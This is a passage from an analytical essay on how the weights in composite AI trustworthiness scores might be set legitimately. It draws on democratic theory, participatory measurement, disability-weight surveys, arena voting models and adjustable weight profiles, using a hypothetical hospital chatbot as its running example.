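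He proposes that scientists base their main results on democratic values, meaning roughly those of the public or its representatives. They could identify these through opinion surveys, referendums or organised deliberation. If the public fell into two distinct camps, there might be two sets of democratic values. Scientists could still publish an alternative analysis based on their own values, as long as they labelled it clearly. If trustworthiness scores worked this way, a developer and its fiercest critic, testing the same model competently, would reach about the same headline grade.

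Schroeder argues that people in the minority should accept such a grade because their values went into the process too, and because democracies regularly impose decisions on those who lose a vote. He concedes that this argument works better for public policy than for private life. In his example, a study based on democratic values finds a pesticide safe, but Sally is far more cautious about her health than most people. She should accept that the government may permit the pesticide, but she needn't use it in her own garden. A health ministry that decides which chatbots hospitals may buy therefore has more reason to use the public's weights than a games studio choosing a model for its own staff.

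The public's values can also be unjust. Schroeder, in *The Limits of Democratizing Science*, considers what scientists should do if the people they consult propose to believe white patients' reports of pain and question those of black patients. He first rejects two tempting answers:

- Scientists could refuse to use values that they strongly oppose. But that would protect the scientists' consciences, when the people who need protection are the victims of racism. It would also make refusal optional, though scientists have a duty to refuse.
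- Scientists could overrule the public whenever it makes a grave moral error. But they disagree about what counts as one, so their own values would again shape the results. And because the gravity of an error depends partly on its consequences, a famous research group might have to reject a judgment that an obscure one could accept.

Schroeder argues that scientists should reject values that conflict with the foundations of democratic authority. Majorities deserve deference because citizens are equals, so a majority can't use that deference to treat some citizens as inferior. This rules out racist and sexist values but allows many other mistaken ones. For example, if the public cares little about animal welfare, scientists who want to democratise their work have to accept that, even if the public is badly wrong.

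To apply Schroeder's test to AI ratings, an evaluator would have to ask people for their reasons as well as their weights before deciding which answers to exclude. Suppose a survey finds that the public would give fairness only 5% of the weight. Some respondents may have chosen 5% because they think immigrants' health matters less than other people's, a reason the test rules out. Others may have chosen the same figure because they think narrowing the accuracy gap would expose too many private records, a reason the test allows.

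Many people have no settled view on how much robustness they would give up for privacy. Schroeder allows for "laundering" values that are unrefined or rest on false beliefs, but laundering is easier when a view already exists. If people form a view only after a briefing, whoever writes the briefing can influence the weights, so the evaluator has to justify the briefing as well.

It is also unclear which public should count. Schroeder leaves this question for later work, saying that it is especially pressing for international research. It is just as pressing for a general-purpose chatbot, which people in dozens of countries may choose from the same leaderboard. A single worldwide average would let the most populous countries outvote the rest, while separate national weights would produce many rankings.

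Equal influence can't be all that matters, either. Estlund observes that if democracy's value lay only in its fairness, a country could replace elections with coin flips, since everyone would have the same zero chance of affecting the result. A leaderboard could likewise use random weights. Few people would accept the resulting score as a reason to ban a product, because they also expect a decision procedure to do better than chance at finding a good answer. Polling people who have never thought about the question may not do much better than choosing weights at random.

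### The people at risk

Anna Alexandrova and Mark Fabian (2022), in *Democratising Measurement*, argue for a smaller and better-informed group. They want thick concepts such as well-being to be defined through a legitimate political process that includes everyone with a stake in the research, especially when the measure will guide public policy. They prefer this to letting researchers define the word however they like, as a technical term, or make the value judgment themselves. They tested the political process with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity, where researchers, staff and people who had experienced financial hardship worked out together what it means to thrive.

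If Alder's hospital followed this example, patients and nurses would join the laboratory before it chose any tests, so they could influence much more than the weights. A patient might point out that a chatbot can refuse every harmful request and still frighten people into staying at home, and the laboratory could add a test for that. A survey about weights comes too late for such changes, because the laboratory has already chosen the dimensions and scales.

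Turn2us knew fairly well whom it served, but the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't. The model's users may include pupils, programmers and doctors, and it also affects people who have never used it, such as the job applicant. A process that included everyone with a stake would have to include almost everyone and would be hard to tell apart from global democracy.

The difficulty is smaller when people evaluate a particular use. The hospital can contact Alder's patients, even though the model underneath Alder has no equivalent group to contact. But some risks can't be divided up by use. If the same model could help someone make a biological weapon, the patients of one hospital have no better claim than anybody else to decide how much that risk counts.

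Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, take the argument for participation further and claim that current benchmarking is a form of structural injustice. They borrow the idea from the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who used it for harms that arise when many people follow accepted rules, often without meaning any harm. Young listed five "faces of oppression", and Branford and Kraft find four of them in AI benchmarking:

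- Exploitation: researchers work to improve scores on public benchmarks, while rich companies are best placed to turn the progress into products and prestige.
- Marginalisation: researchers who can't afford to compete, or who work on less widely used languages, get little recognition.
- Powerlessness: users base practical decisions on scores that they can't contest, audit or reinterpret.
- Cultural imperialism: the perspective of mostly Western institutions passes for a neutral standard.

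Branford and Kraft call the injustice avoidable because influential companies and laboratories could change the system but mostly benefit from it. One of their examples is FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI paid for and then used to advertise its o3 model. The two companies involved kept their partnership secret until the model's release, and OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the questions. Branford and Kraft conclude that regulators should require "true democratic oversight" of AI tools, through repeated evaluations for particular uses and settings in which people can deliberate and challenge decisions.

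Much of Branford and Kraft's evidence concerns benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and three of the four faces mainly describe harms to researchers and under-represented groups. Powerlessness is the face that bears most directly on weights. Young also had a separate category, domination, for people whom institutions exclude from decisions. Branford and Kraft think benchmarking may involve domination too, but they leave it aside for lack of space, though it would have supported their conclusion more directly. A small laboratory that can't afford to compete might need money more than a vote, whereas democratic oversight would give a patient the say they lack over Alder's accuracy gap.

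Participation is slow and expensive, and companies can capture it. The delay and expense are manageable if people don't have to take part in every test. A panel of patients could decide once every few years how many leaks are as bad as one dosing error, and the laboratory could apply the answer to each new model within days. People would have to do much less than in the recurring evaluations that Branford and Kraft want, but the weights would leave out new kinds of harm until the panel met again.

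Capture is harder to prevent. A supplier can fund friendly patients' groups or send paid staff to every meeting, as large companies already do on the European standards committee. If this works, the supplier gets the weights it wanted and the appearance of public approval, so a captured panel can be worse than an openly commercial rating. Branford and Kraft see part of this danger, citing critics who say that open voting platforms such as Chatbot Arena, where anyone can compare two models' answers, are wrongly marketed as democratic. Companies use the votes to improve their products, while the voters cannot deliberate or reject the question.

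Branford and Kraft want communities to run such projects themselves and keep the benefits, and they want regulators to provide the venues. That would reduce dependence on companies, but a regulator that provides the venue can influence who attends. Expert evaluation is also open to capture, as FrontierMath suggests. The risk of capture is therefore a reason to publish who pays and who takes part under either system, but it doesn't by itself favour leaving the weights to experts.

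### Fair procedure

People who can't agree on weights might still agree on how to choose them. In *Limits to Health Care*, Norman Daniels and James Sabin (1997) made this argument about American health insurers, which have to refuse some treatments because money is limited. Patients, doctors and insurers disagree about which principles should decide who goes without. Daniels and Sabin therefore set four conditions for the decision process, an approach they call accountability for reasonableness. The right-hand column of the table applies the conditions to Alder's grade.

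| Condition | What it asks of an insurer | What it could mean for Alder's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Publish decisions and the reasons for them | Publish the weights, scales and pass marks, and explain each one |
| Relevance | Give reasons that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting patients' needs with limited resources | Defend the weight on privacy by its effect on patients, not by how well the supplier scores on it |
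| Revision and appeal | Let people challenge decisions, and change them when new evidence or arguments appear | Let patients and suppliers contest the weights as well as the test results |
| Enforcement | Make sure, through regulation or otherwise, that the insurer meets the other three conditions | Have an outside body check that the laboratory answers appeals |

The relevance condition would change some existing practice. TrustLLM doesn't test transparency because transparency is hard to benchmark. Fair-minded patients could accept that as a reason not to test it, but it isn't a reason to think transparency doesn't matter. An evaluator could meet the condition by stating next to the score that it omits transparency, or by not grading models whose developers disclose too little.

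But the conditions don't determine what the weights should be. One laboratory might give safety the most weight because wrong doses kill, and another might give privacy the most weight because frightened patients hide their symptoms. Both reasons are relevant, and each laboratory could publish its reason and hear appeals. The conditions also don't determine who should set the weights, since Alder's own supplier could set them and meet all four.

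Defenders can reply that people who disagree about principles shouldn't expect a procedure to produce a single answer, and that a patient who loses after a fair hearing has less to complain about than one who never got a hearing. That is a good reply when the decision-maker already has some right to decide, as an insurer does because it has contracts with its members and has to ration care. A laboratory that nobody has appointed can use the four conditions to exercise its influence more fairly, but holding hearings doesn't give it a right to bind hospitals.

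Estlund uses the jury trial to show how authority can depend on both procedure and knowledge. A properly conducted trial binds people even when the jury gets the answer wrong. The jailer may not release a prisoner just because he privately believes the prisoner is innocent, and nobody may punish a defendant whom the jury has acquitted. The verdict binds people partly because evidence, cross-examination and deliberation make it more likely to be correct. Estlund thinks that, within limits, democratic laws bind people for a similar reason, even if some expert would have decided better. They come from a procedure that does better than chance and that people with very different views can accept.

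Suppose a regulator hears patients, doctors and suppliers, publishes its reasons and limits accuracy gaps to 10 percentage points for hospital chatbots. Suppose also that a patients' group argued for 3 points and was right. On Estlund's account, a hospital would still have to reject a chatbot with a 12-point gap and couldn't accuse a supplier of breaking the rule with an 8-point gap. The group could still say the limit is unjust and campaign to change it. It would have a much stronger objection if the regulator had copied the figure from a supplier's brochure, because that procedure gives nobody a reason to expect a good answer.

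### Must authority rise with the stakes?

A blogger who ranks chatbots doesn't need a jury. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* separates an expert's advice, which people are free to ignore, from the authority to impose duties on them and from the moral justification for coercing them. Trustworthiness scores can play a part in all three, and it seems reasonable to ask for more as they move from advice to force. One possible scale looks like this:

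| Use of the score | What it does to people | What the decision-maker should be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| A blog ranks chatbots | Gives readers advice | Competent tests, honest reporting and a clear statement of the weights |
| A hospital buys only chatbots with a B or better | Decides for its patients | Also, reasons that suit its patients and a way for them to complain |
| A health service sets the same rule for every hospital | Binds hospitals and leaves patients with few alternatives | Also, a public mandate, a hearing for the people affected and a right of appeal |
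| A law bans chatbots below a B | Coerces suppliers and removes products from everybody's reach | Also, a clear decision by the legislature and review by the courts |

The scale depends on more than legal force. A ranking that steers every hospital to the same supplier could affect more patients than a law that bans one obscure product. Schroeder's objection to judging values by their consequences suggests one difficulty. If influence alone determined how much warrant an evaluator needed, an acceptable ranking could become illegitimate just because a newspaper quoted it. Requiring a public mandate for influential rankings would also silence critics just as people began to listen to them.

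It makes more sense for an evaluator's duties to grow gradually. As more people rely on its score, the evaluator should disclose more, correct errors faster and listen seriously to the people at risk, but it can keep its right to publish. Branford and Kraft similarly argue that those with the most power to change an unjust system bear the most responsibility for changing it.

High stakes can also be a reason to act quickly and rely on experts. If a regulator learns that a chatbot is recommending lethal doses, it can't wait for a panel of patients. It rarely needs one, because everybody agrees that the chatbot should stop, and no weight on privacy or fairness could change that. The regulator can suspend the product based on what experts say about the facts and hold a hearing afterwards. The argument from urgency is much weaker when a composite score falls from 80.1 to 79.8, because the verdict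 then depends on the exact weights, and people have had time to discuss them.

If regulators wait for a perfect mandate before limiting accuracy gaps, suppliers will go on setting their own limits, and patients will live with the results. So an imperfect public procedure should be compared with the supplier's private decision, which usually has a weaker claim to bind patients on every ground except technical knowledge.

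A health ministry that wrote a blogger's ranking into its purchasing rules would have to justify the ranking's weights, just as a hospital would if it chose its supplier by the AI Safety Index. The ministry would have to examine the weights, hear objections and be able to change them. It couldn't change them if its rules automatically adopted whatever grades the blogger published next.

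## Can the weights be taken from users or the public?

An evaluator who wants the public's weights has to ask people for them, and the answers depend heavily on the question. Decision analysts, who help people choose between options with different strengths, mostly use four methods for asking.

### Four ways to ask

The quickest way to ask people for weights is a points budget, in which each patient at Alder's hospital would get 100 points to divide among safety, privacy, fairness and robustness. People tend to start from an equal split and adjust too little, so whoever writes the list has some control over the answers. If the laboratory replaces "privacy" with "privacy of medical records" and "privacy of contact details", the two entries together usually get more points than "privacy" got alone.

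In the analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, people compare two dimensions at a time. A patient might call safety moderately more important than privacy, privacy moderately more important than fairness, and safety strongly more important than fairness. The method counts "moderately" as 3 and "strongly" as 5, on a scale that ends at 9. These answers aren't quite consistent, since 3 × 3 is 9, so the analyst averages out the conflict. One standard way is to take the geometric mean of each dimension's comparisons, including a 1 for the comparison with itself:

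- Safety: (1 × 3 × 5)^(1/3) ≈ 2.47
- Privacy: (1/3 × 1 × 3)^(1/3) = 1
- Fairness: (1/5 × 1/3 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.41

Dividing each by the total gives weights of 64%, 26% and 10%. Analysts can use conflicts between answers to spot careless ones, but eight dimensions need 28 pairwise comparisons. The weights also depend on the numbers Saaty assigned to the patient's words. If "moderately" counted as 2 and "strongly" as 3, the same answers would give 54%, 30% and 16%.

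Both methods usually involve asking people how important each dimension is, without telling them how much the options differ on it. Suppose the chatbots on the hospital's shortlist score between 80 and 95 on safety and between 60 and 90 on privacy. In swing weighting, a manager imagines a chatbot with the lowest score on both and decides which score to raise to the top of its range first. She picks privacy and gives that improvement 100 points. Raising safety from 80 to 95 seems three quarters as valuable to her, so she gives it 75. The privacy score rises by 30 and the safety score by 15, so each unit of privacy is worth 100/30, or about 3.3, and each unit of safety 75/15, or 5. The weights are therefore 60% for safety and 40% for privacy.

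Had she given the same 100 and 75 in reply to "how important is privacy?", the laboratory would have set privacy at 57% and safety at 43%. That could change the purchase:

| | Safety | Privacy | Score with swing weights | Score with "importance" weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot K | 95 | 70 | 85.0 | 80.7 |
| Chatbot L | 80 | 88 | 83.2 | 84.6 |

If every chatbot scored between 84 and 86 on privacy, a user should give the improvement from 84 to 86 very few points, however much she cared about privacy. In practice, when the range of scores halves, people tend to cut the points they assign by less than half, so each point of the score gets more weight even though their values haven't changed.

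In a choice experiment, each person picks between two described systems instead of giving numerical weights. For example, one chatbot might cause four dosing errors and ten leaks a year, and another two errors and thirty leaks. If people split evenly, they consider two dosing errors about as bad as twenty leaks. With enough such choices, a statistician can work out all the trade-off ratios. However, the choices are hypothetical, and many people simplify them by looking at only one feature.

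Waggoner (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking*, proposes weighting AI benchmarks this way. Groups such as end users and domain experts would take a choice survey, which yields a value for each level of each metric. The evaluator would add up a metric's values, convert the total to a weight and combine the groups' weights. An update rule would then adjust the weights as preferences and models changed. The proposal is purely theoretical so far, and its details matter a good deal:

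- Waggoner lists three possible formulas for the conversion. If one metric's total is 2 and another's is 1, the first gets 2 times the weight under the linear formula, 2.7 times under the exponential one and 1.2 times under the logistic one.
- Adding up the values makes a weight depend on how many levels the survey shows. If privacy scores of 60, 75 and 90 are worth 0, 1 and 2, the total is 3, but a survey that left out the middle level would give 2. (Marketing researchers usually avoid this by taking the gap between the best level and the worst.)
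- Each group also has a weight of its own, which could reflect its size or "institutional priority". Waggoner notes that no group can dominate unless these weights give it higher authority. Somebody has to set them, and no survey of the groups' preferences could say how.

### From ten experts to sixty thousand people

The best-documented case of taking weights from the public comes from medicine. The Global Burden of Disease study compares the harm done by hundreds of diseases and injuries, in units called disability-adjusted life years:

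years of life lost + (years lived with a condition × its disability weight)

A disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a loss as bad as death. If a condition has a weight of 0.2, living with it for five years counts as much as losing one year of life, so the weight is a trade-off ratio.

Experts set the weights at first. *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* reports that a panel of ten valued 483 health states for the 1996 version. They used the person trade-off, in which people compare extending the lives of healthy people with extending the lives of people who have a condition. If a year of life for 1,000 healthy people seems as valuable as a year for 2,500 blind people, the weight for blindness is 1 − 1,000/2,500, or 0.6. The forum post *Disability Weights* describes how the panel met in Geneva, agreed on values for 22 conditions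 and placed the others by comparison with them. Nine repeat exercises gave similar results on average, so the weights did not depend on one panel, but those groups were also made up of experts. Critics objected to relying on health professionals and to using a question that values disabled people's lives less.

The 2010 version replaced the panel with a survey. In *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012) surveyed 13,902 people in households in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and 16,328 people online. Respondents read short descriptions of two people with different health problems and said which one was healthier. People disagree more often about conditions of similar severity, so the researchers could use the amount of disagreement to estimate how far apart conditions were in severity.

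The surveys agreed well. Each survey's results correlated at 0.9 or higher with the pooled results, except in Bangladesh (0.75). Results from the online group, 93% of whom had higher education, correlated at 0.89 with those from the Tanzanian sample, a third of whom had no schooling. The old and new weights correlated less closely, at 0.70 across the 126 health states that both versions covered, and some weights changed drastically. The figures for diarrhoea and cancer below come from *Estimating the effectiveness of a hospital's interventions in India*, and the others from Salomon and colleagues.

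| Condition | Earlier weight | 2010 weight |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated terminal cancer | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Blindness | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Infertility | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Severe diarrhoea | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Untreated epilepsy | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Acute low back pain | 0.06 | 0.27 |

Under the earlier weights, a year of blindness was as bad as ten years of acute back pain, but under the new ones it is less bad than one year of such pain. A health ministry that used these figures to set priorities would have had to move money from eye care to back care.

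The researchers had also changed the question. Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, explain that the 1996 weights reflected the value society places on averting a disease, while the weights since 2010 reflect only how healthy a person is. For example, a couple who can't have children may suffer a great deal, yet most people wouldn't call them unhealthy. Salomon and colleagues give the new question as a possible reason for the lower weight on blindness. Since the respondents, the question and the descriptions all changed together, we can't tell from the results how much of the difference comes from asking the public instead of experts.

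The next round showed more clearly how the descriptions affected the weights. *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues, 2015) added 30,660 people from Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. Doubling the sample hardly changed most weights. The old and new results had a correlation of 0.992, partly because the new analysis included the old answers. But the researchers also rewrote 30 descriptions, some of which had left out important effects. Once the description of complete hearing loss mentioned social isolation, its weight rose more than sixfold, from 0.033 to 0.215. Adding incontinence to the description of a treated spinal injury below the neck raised its weight by a similar factor, from 0.047 to 0.296.

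People also found real trade-offs much harder than simple comparisons. To fix the ends of the scale, some respondents had to choose between preventing 1,000 rapid deaths and preventing a larger number of cases of a lifelong illness. Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*, varied the larger number from 1,500 to 10,000. That should have changed many minds, but the share choosing to prevent the illness rose by only 12 percentage points among the least educated respondents and 19 among the most educated. The researchers judged these answers too noisy to use. (The simple comparisons were noisy as well. People who saw the same pair twice in the same order gave the same answer 75% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.)

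The 2013 weights therefore still relied on the 2010 trade-off answers, which came only from the online survey. More than 60,000 people had helped decide which conditions are worse, but the exchange rate between illness and death came from a much smaller, self-selected and highly educated group. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to copy the method for AI, because a composite score needs exchange rates.

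High correlations can hide large disagreements, too. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* surveyed 37,318 people in Japan and found weights that were highly correlated with the 2013 ones, yet 55 of 226 differed by more than a factor of two. Doubling a trade-off ratio changes the policy, which favours using local weights for local decisions. This is already normal for the quality-adjusted life year, a related measure. Turner and colleagues add that many agencies let the general public value health states while patients report which states they are in. A hospital could divide the work similarly, with the public judging how many leaks are as bad as a dosing error and Alder's patients reporting what happens to them.

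### When people disagree

Even if users reported their weights accurately, those weights would still have to be combined. Suppose half of the users care only about safety and the other half only about fairness, and three models are available.

| Model | Safety | Fairness | Score with averaged weights | Share of first choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50% |
| F | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
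| M | 55 | 55 | 55 | 0% |

Averaging everyone's weights gives 50% for each dimension and ranks M first, although nobody would choose it. Counting first choices produces a tie between S and F. M is a defensible choice if everyone has to share one model, because either S or F would give half of the users a score of zero on the only thing they care about. But if users can each pick their own model, recommending M makes all of them worse off.

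The average also protects the minority less than it seems to. If *p* is the share of users who care about safety, S scores 100*p*, so it overtakes M once *p* exceeds 55%. The other 45% then see a model with no fairness ranked first. Having people vote by ranking the models wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because of Arrow's theorem.

Averages also reward exaggeration. In a panel of 100, ten people who want privacy to have 40% of the weight can claim to want 100%, and raise the average by six percentage points. A supplier with friends on the panel could exploit this. The median is harder to manipulate. If 40% is already above the median, those ten can't raise it by claiming more. But medians needn't add up to 100%. If three people each give 60% to a different dimension and 20% to each of the other two, all three medians are 20%. They total only 60%, so the evaluator has to rescale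 them.

### What an arena's votes leave out

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, skips the weights and collects votes on which of two unnamed models gave the better answer. The site then fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model *x* a single quality score *θ*ₓ and assumes that

probability that *x* beats *y* = 1 / (1 + e^(*θ*ᵧ − *θ*ₓ))

The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't take into account who is voting. *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, shows how this can fail a large minority of users. Suppose 60% of users rank six models from *a* down to *f*, and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. Bradley–Terry ranks *a*, *b* and *c* highest. If people try just the top three, 40% of them see only their three least favourite models.

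Nobody could detect this from the site's vote totals. The paper also describes a population in which every pair of models gets exactly the same share of votes, but everybody's favourite is *a*, *b* or *c*. Telling the two populations apart requires a record of which votes came from the same person.

To fix this, the researchers propose a condition called local stability. The top *k* models are locally stable unless more than 1/*k* of users prefer the same outside model to all *k*. In the example, 40% of users, more than a third, prefer *f* to each of the top three, so *f* should be among them. A ranking that began *a*, *f*, *b* would meet the condition for *k* = 3, because everyone's favourite would be in the top three.

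They also designed ways to build such rankings from a limited number of comparisons per user, which grows roughly in proportion to *k*. The proven guarantee is weak. For a full ranking, the best version ensures only that no more than about 64/*k* of users prefer some outside model to the whole top *k*. For a top ten, that limit is above 100% of users, so it rules out nothing. The methods did much better in simulations. The researchers took 20 leading models from LMArena data and treated each of the 20 largest prompt categories as a group of users with similar tastes. When users stuck closely to their group's ranking, the Bradley–Terry list broke the condition at the top four and the top five. With somewhat more variety within groups, it failed only at the top five, and with a great deal of variety it never failed. The new rankings met the condition at every length.

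Real users may not fall into groups by type of prompt, since the same person might ask for both code and poems. The simulation shows that standard rankings can leave out a large group under plausible conditions, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

A fairer formula also can't include people who never vote. An arena collects votes only from people who visit the site and choose to vote. Someone who votes a hundred times supplies a hundred comparisons, and each new prompt in a conversation often counts as a new contest. A job applicant whom a recruiter screens with a chatbot has no vote unless she happens to visit the site. The agreement between the online and Tanzanian health surveys suggests that self-selection needn't ruin the results, but the researchers knew this only because they had also sampled households at random. An arena could likewise compare its results with those from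 a random sample.

The votes also measure which reply people prefer, rather than which model is more trustworthy. A voter can tell which reply is clearer or friendlier, but usually can't see whether a model would leak someone's records or treat other users worse. A patient may prefer Alder's answer about a dose because it sounds confident, even if the dose is wrong.

### Leaving the weights open

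An evaluator can instead publish the separate scores and let readers weight them. The OECD's Better Life Index let website visitors rate eleven aspects of well-being from 0 to 5 and see how countries compared. A similar page for chatbots could have a slider for each dimension. But a slider labelled "importance" has the same problem with ranges, so the page should also show what each setting means, for instance that one point of safety makes up for 2.5 points of privacy.

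Many people would rather not deal with numbers. THEMIS 5.0, a research project with EU and British funding, has been working with people in healthcare, ports and journalism to test ways of assessing AI. Ruston McAleer and Borotis report that clinicians stressed overall accuracy, journalists worried about differences between languages, and port operators wanted models that stay stable as conditions change. The project's Persona Analyser identifies what a user cares about and summarises it in plain words, for example that a researcher puts fairness above robustness, and gives details on request.

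Ranking fairness above robustness doesn't give a trade-off ratio, since the ranking fits weights of 51% and 49% as well as 90% and 10%, but it can still settle many comparisons. Suppose a user ranks fairness first, robustness second and privacy third, meaning that a point on each counts at least as much as a point on the next. System A leads system B by 6 points on fairness, trails by 4 on robustness and leads by 1 on privacy. Adding these in order gives running totals of 6, 2 and 3. Because the total never falls below zero, A scores at least as high as B under every set of weights in that order. If A trailed by 8 on robustness, the total would drop to −2, and the tool would have to ask the user a harder question, such as how much more fairness counts than robustness.

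Someone who wants no assumptions about weights can list only the cases where one model dominates another. Such a list is hard to dispute but often nearly empty. If *n* dimensions ranked two models independently, the probability that one dominated the other would be 2^(1−*n*), which is 25% for three dimensions and less than 1% for eight. Real dimensions overlap, so dominance is more common than that. Even so, in Steinle's data, 11 of the 21 models on TrustLLM were not dominated by any other, so a hospital choosing one chatbot would still need another way to decide among them.

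Publishing a few complete sets of weights is a practical compromise. *EmbodiedGovBench* recommends showing how systems rank under at least three profiles (equal weights, one that stresses authorised use of a robot's capabilities, and one that stresses accountability) and flagging every pair of systems that changes order. The benchmark's designers still choose the profiles. None of these three stresses the benchmark's other two groups of measures, recovery from failures and safe upgrades, so a reversal that appears only when those are stressed would not be flagged. The profiles also don't change the 18 weights within the four groups. By default, measures in the same group have equal weights, so if each group gets 25%, each of the three measures of authorised use counts for 8.3% of the total and each of the six measures of accountability for 4.2%.

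A page that lets readers adjust the weights still needs default weights to open with. The clearest evidence about defaults comes from other decisions. Many employees keep the contribution rate and investment fund that their employer's pension plan starts them on, although they could change both and have far more at stake than someone glancing at a leaderboard. Journalists who covered the AI Safety Index likewise repeated its ready-made grades. If most readers behave the same way, whoever sets the default weights has nearly as much influence as someone who sets weights that readers can't change. An evaluator could reduce this influence by showing no overall ranking until the reader picks a profile, though some readers would go to a site that shows them a winner immediately.

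Open weights suit buyers, who can each act on their own answer, but a regulator deciding whether hospitals may use Alder has to say yes or no. Local stability doesn't help, because for a single winner (*k* = 1) it allows any model. Using several weight profiles doesn't settle the matter either. If the pass mark is 80, Alder passes with a composite score of 83.8 under the laboratory's original weights, but fails with 79.4 if fairness gets the 40% weight instead of safety.

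The regulator could require a product to pass under every profile, which would ban Alder, or under at least one, which would allow it. The stricter rule gets harder to satisfy with each profile added, while the looser one lets a supplier rely on whichever profile rates its product most favorably. Patients could help write the profiles, but the regulator would still have to choose between the rules and explain that choice to the people it disadvantages.
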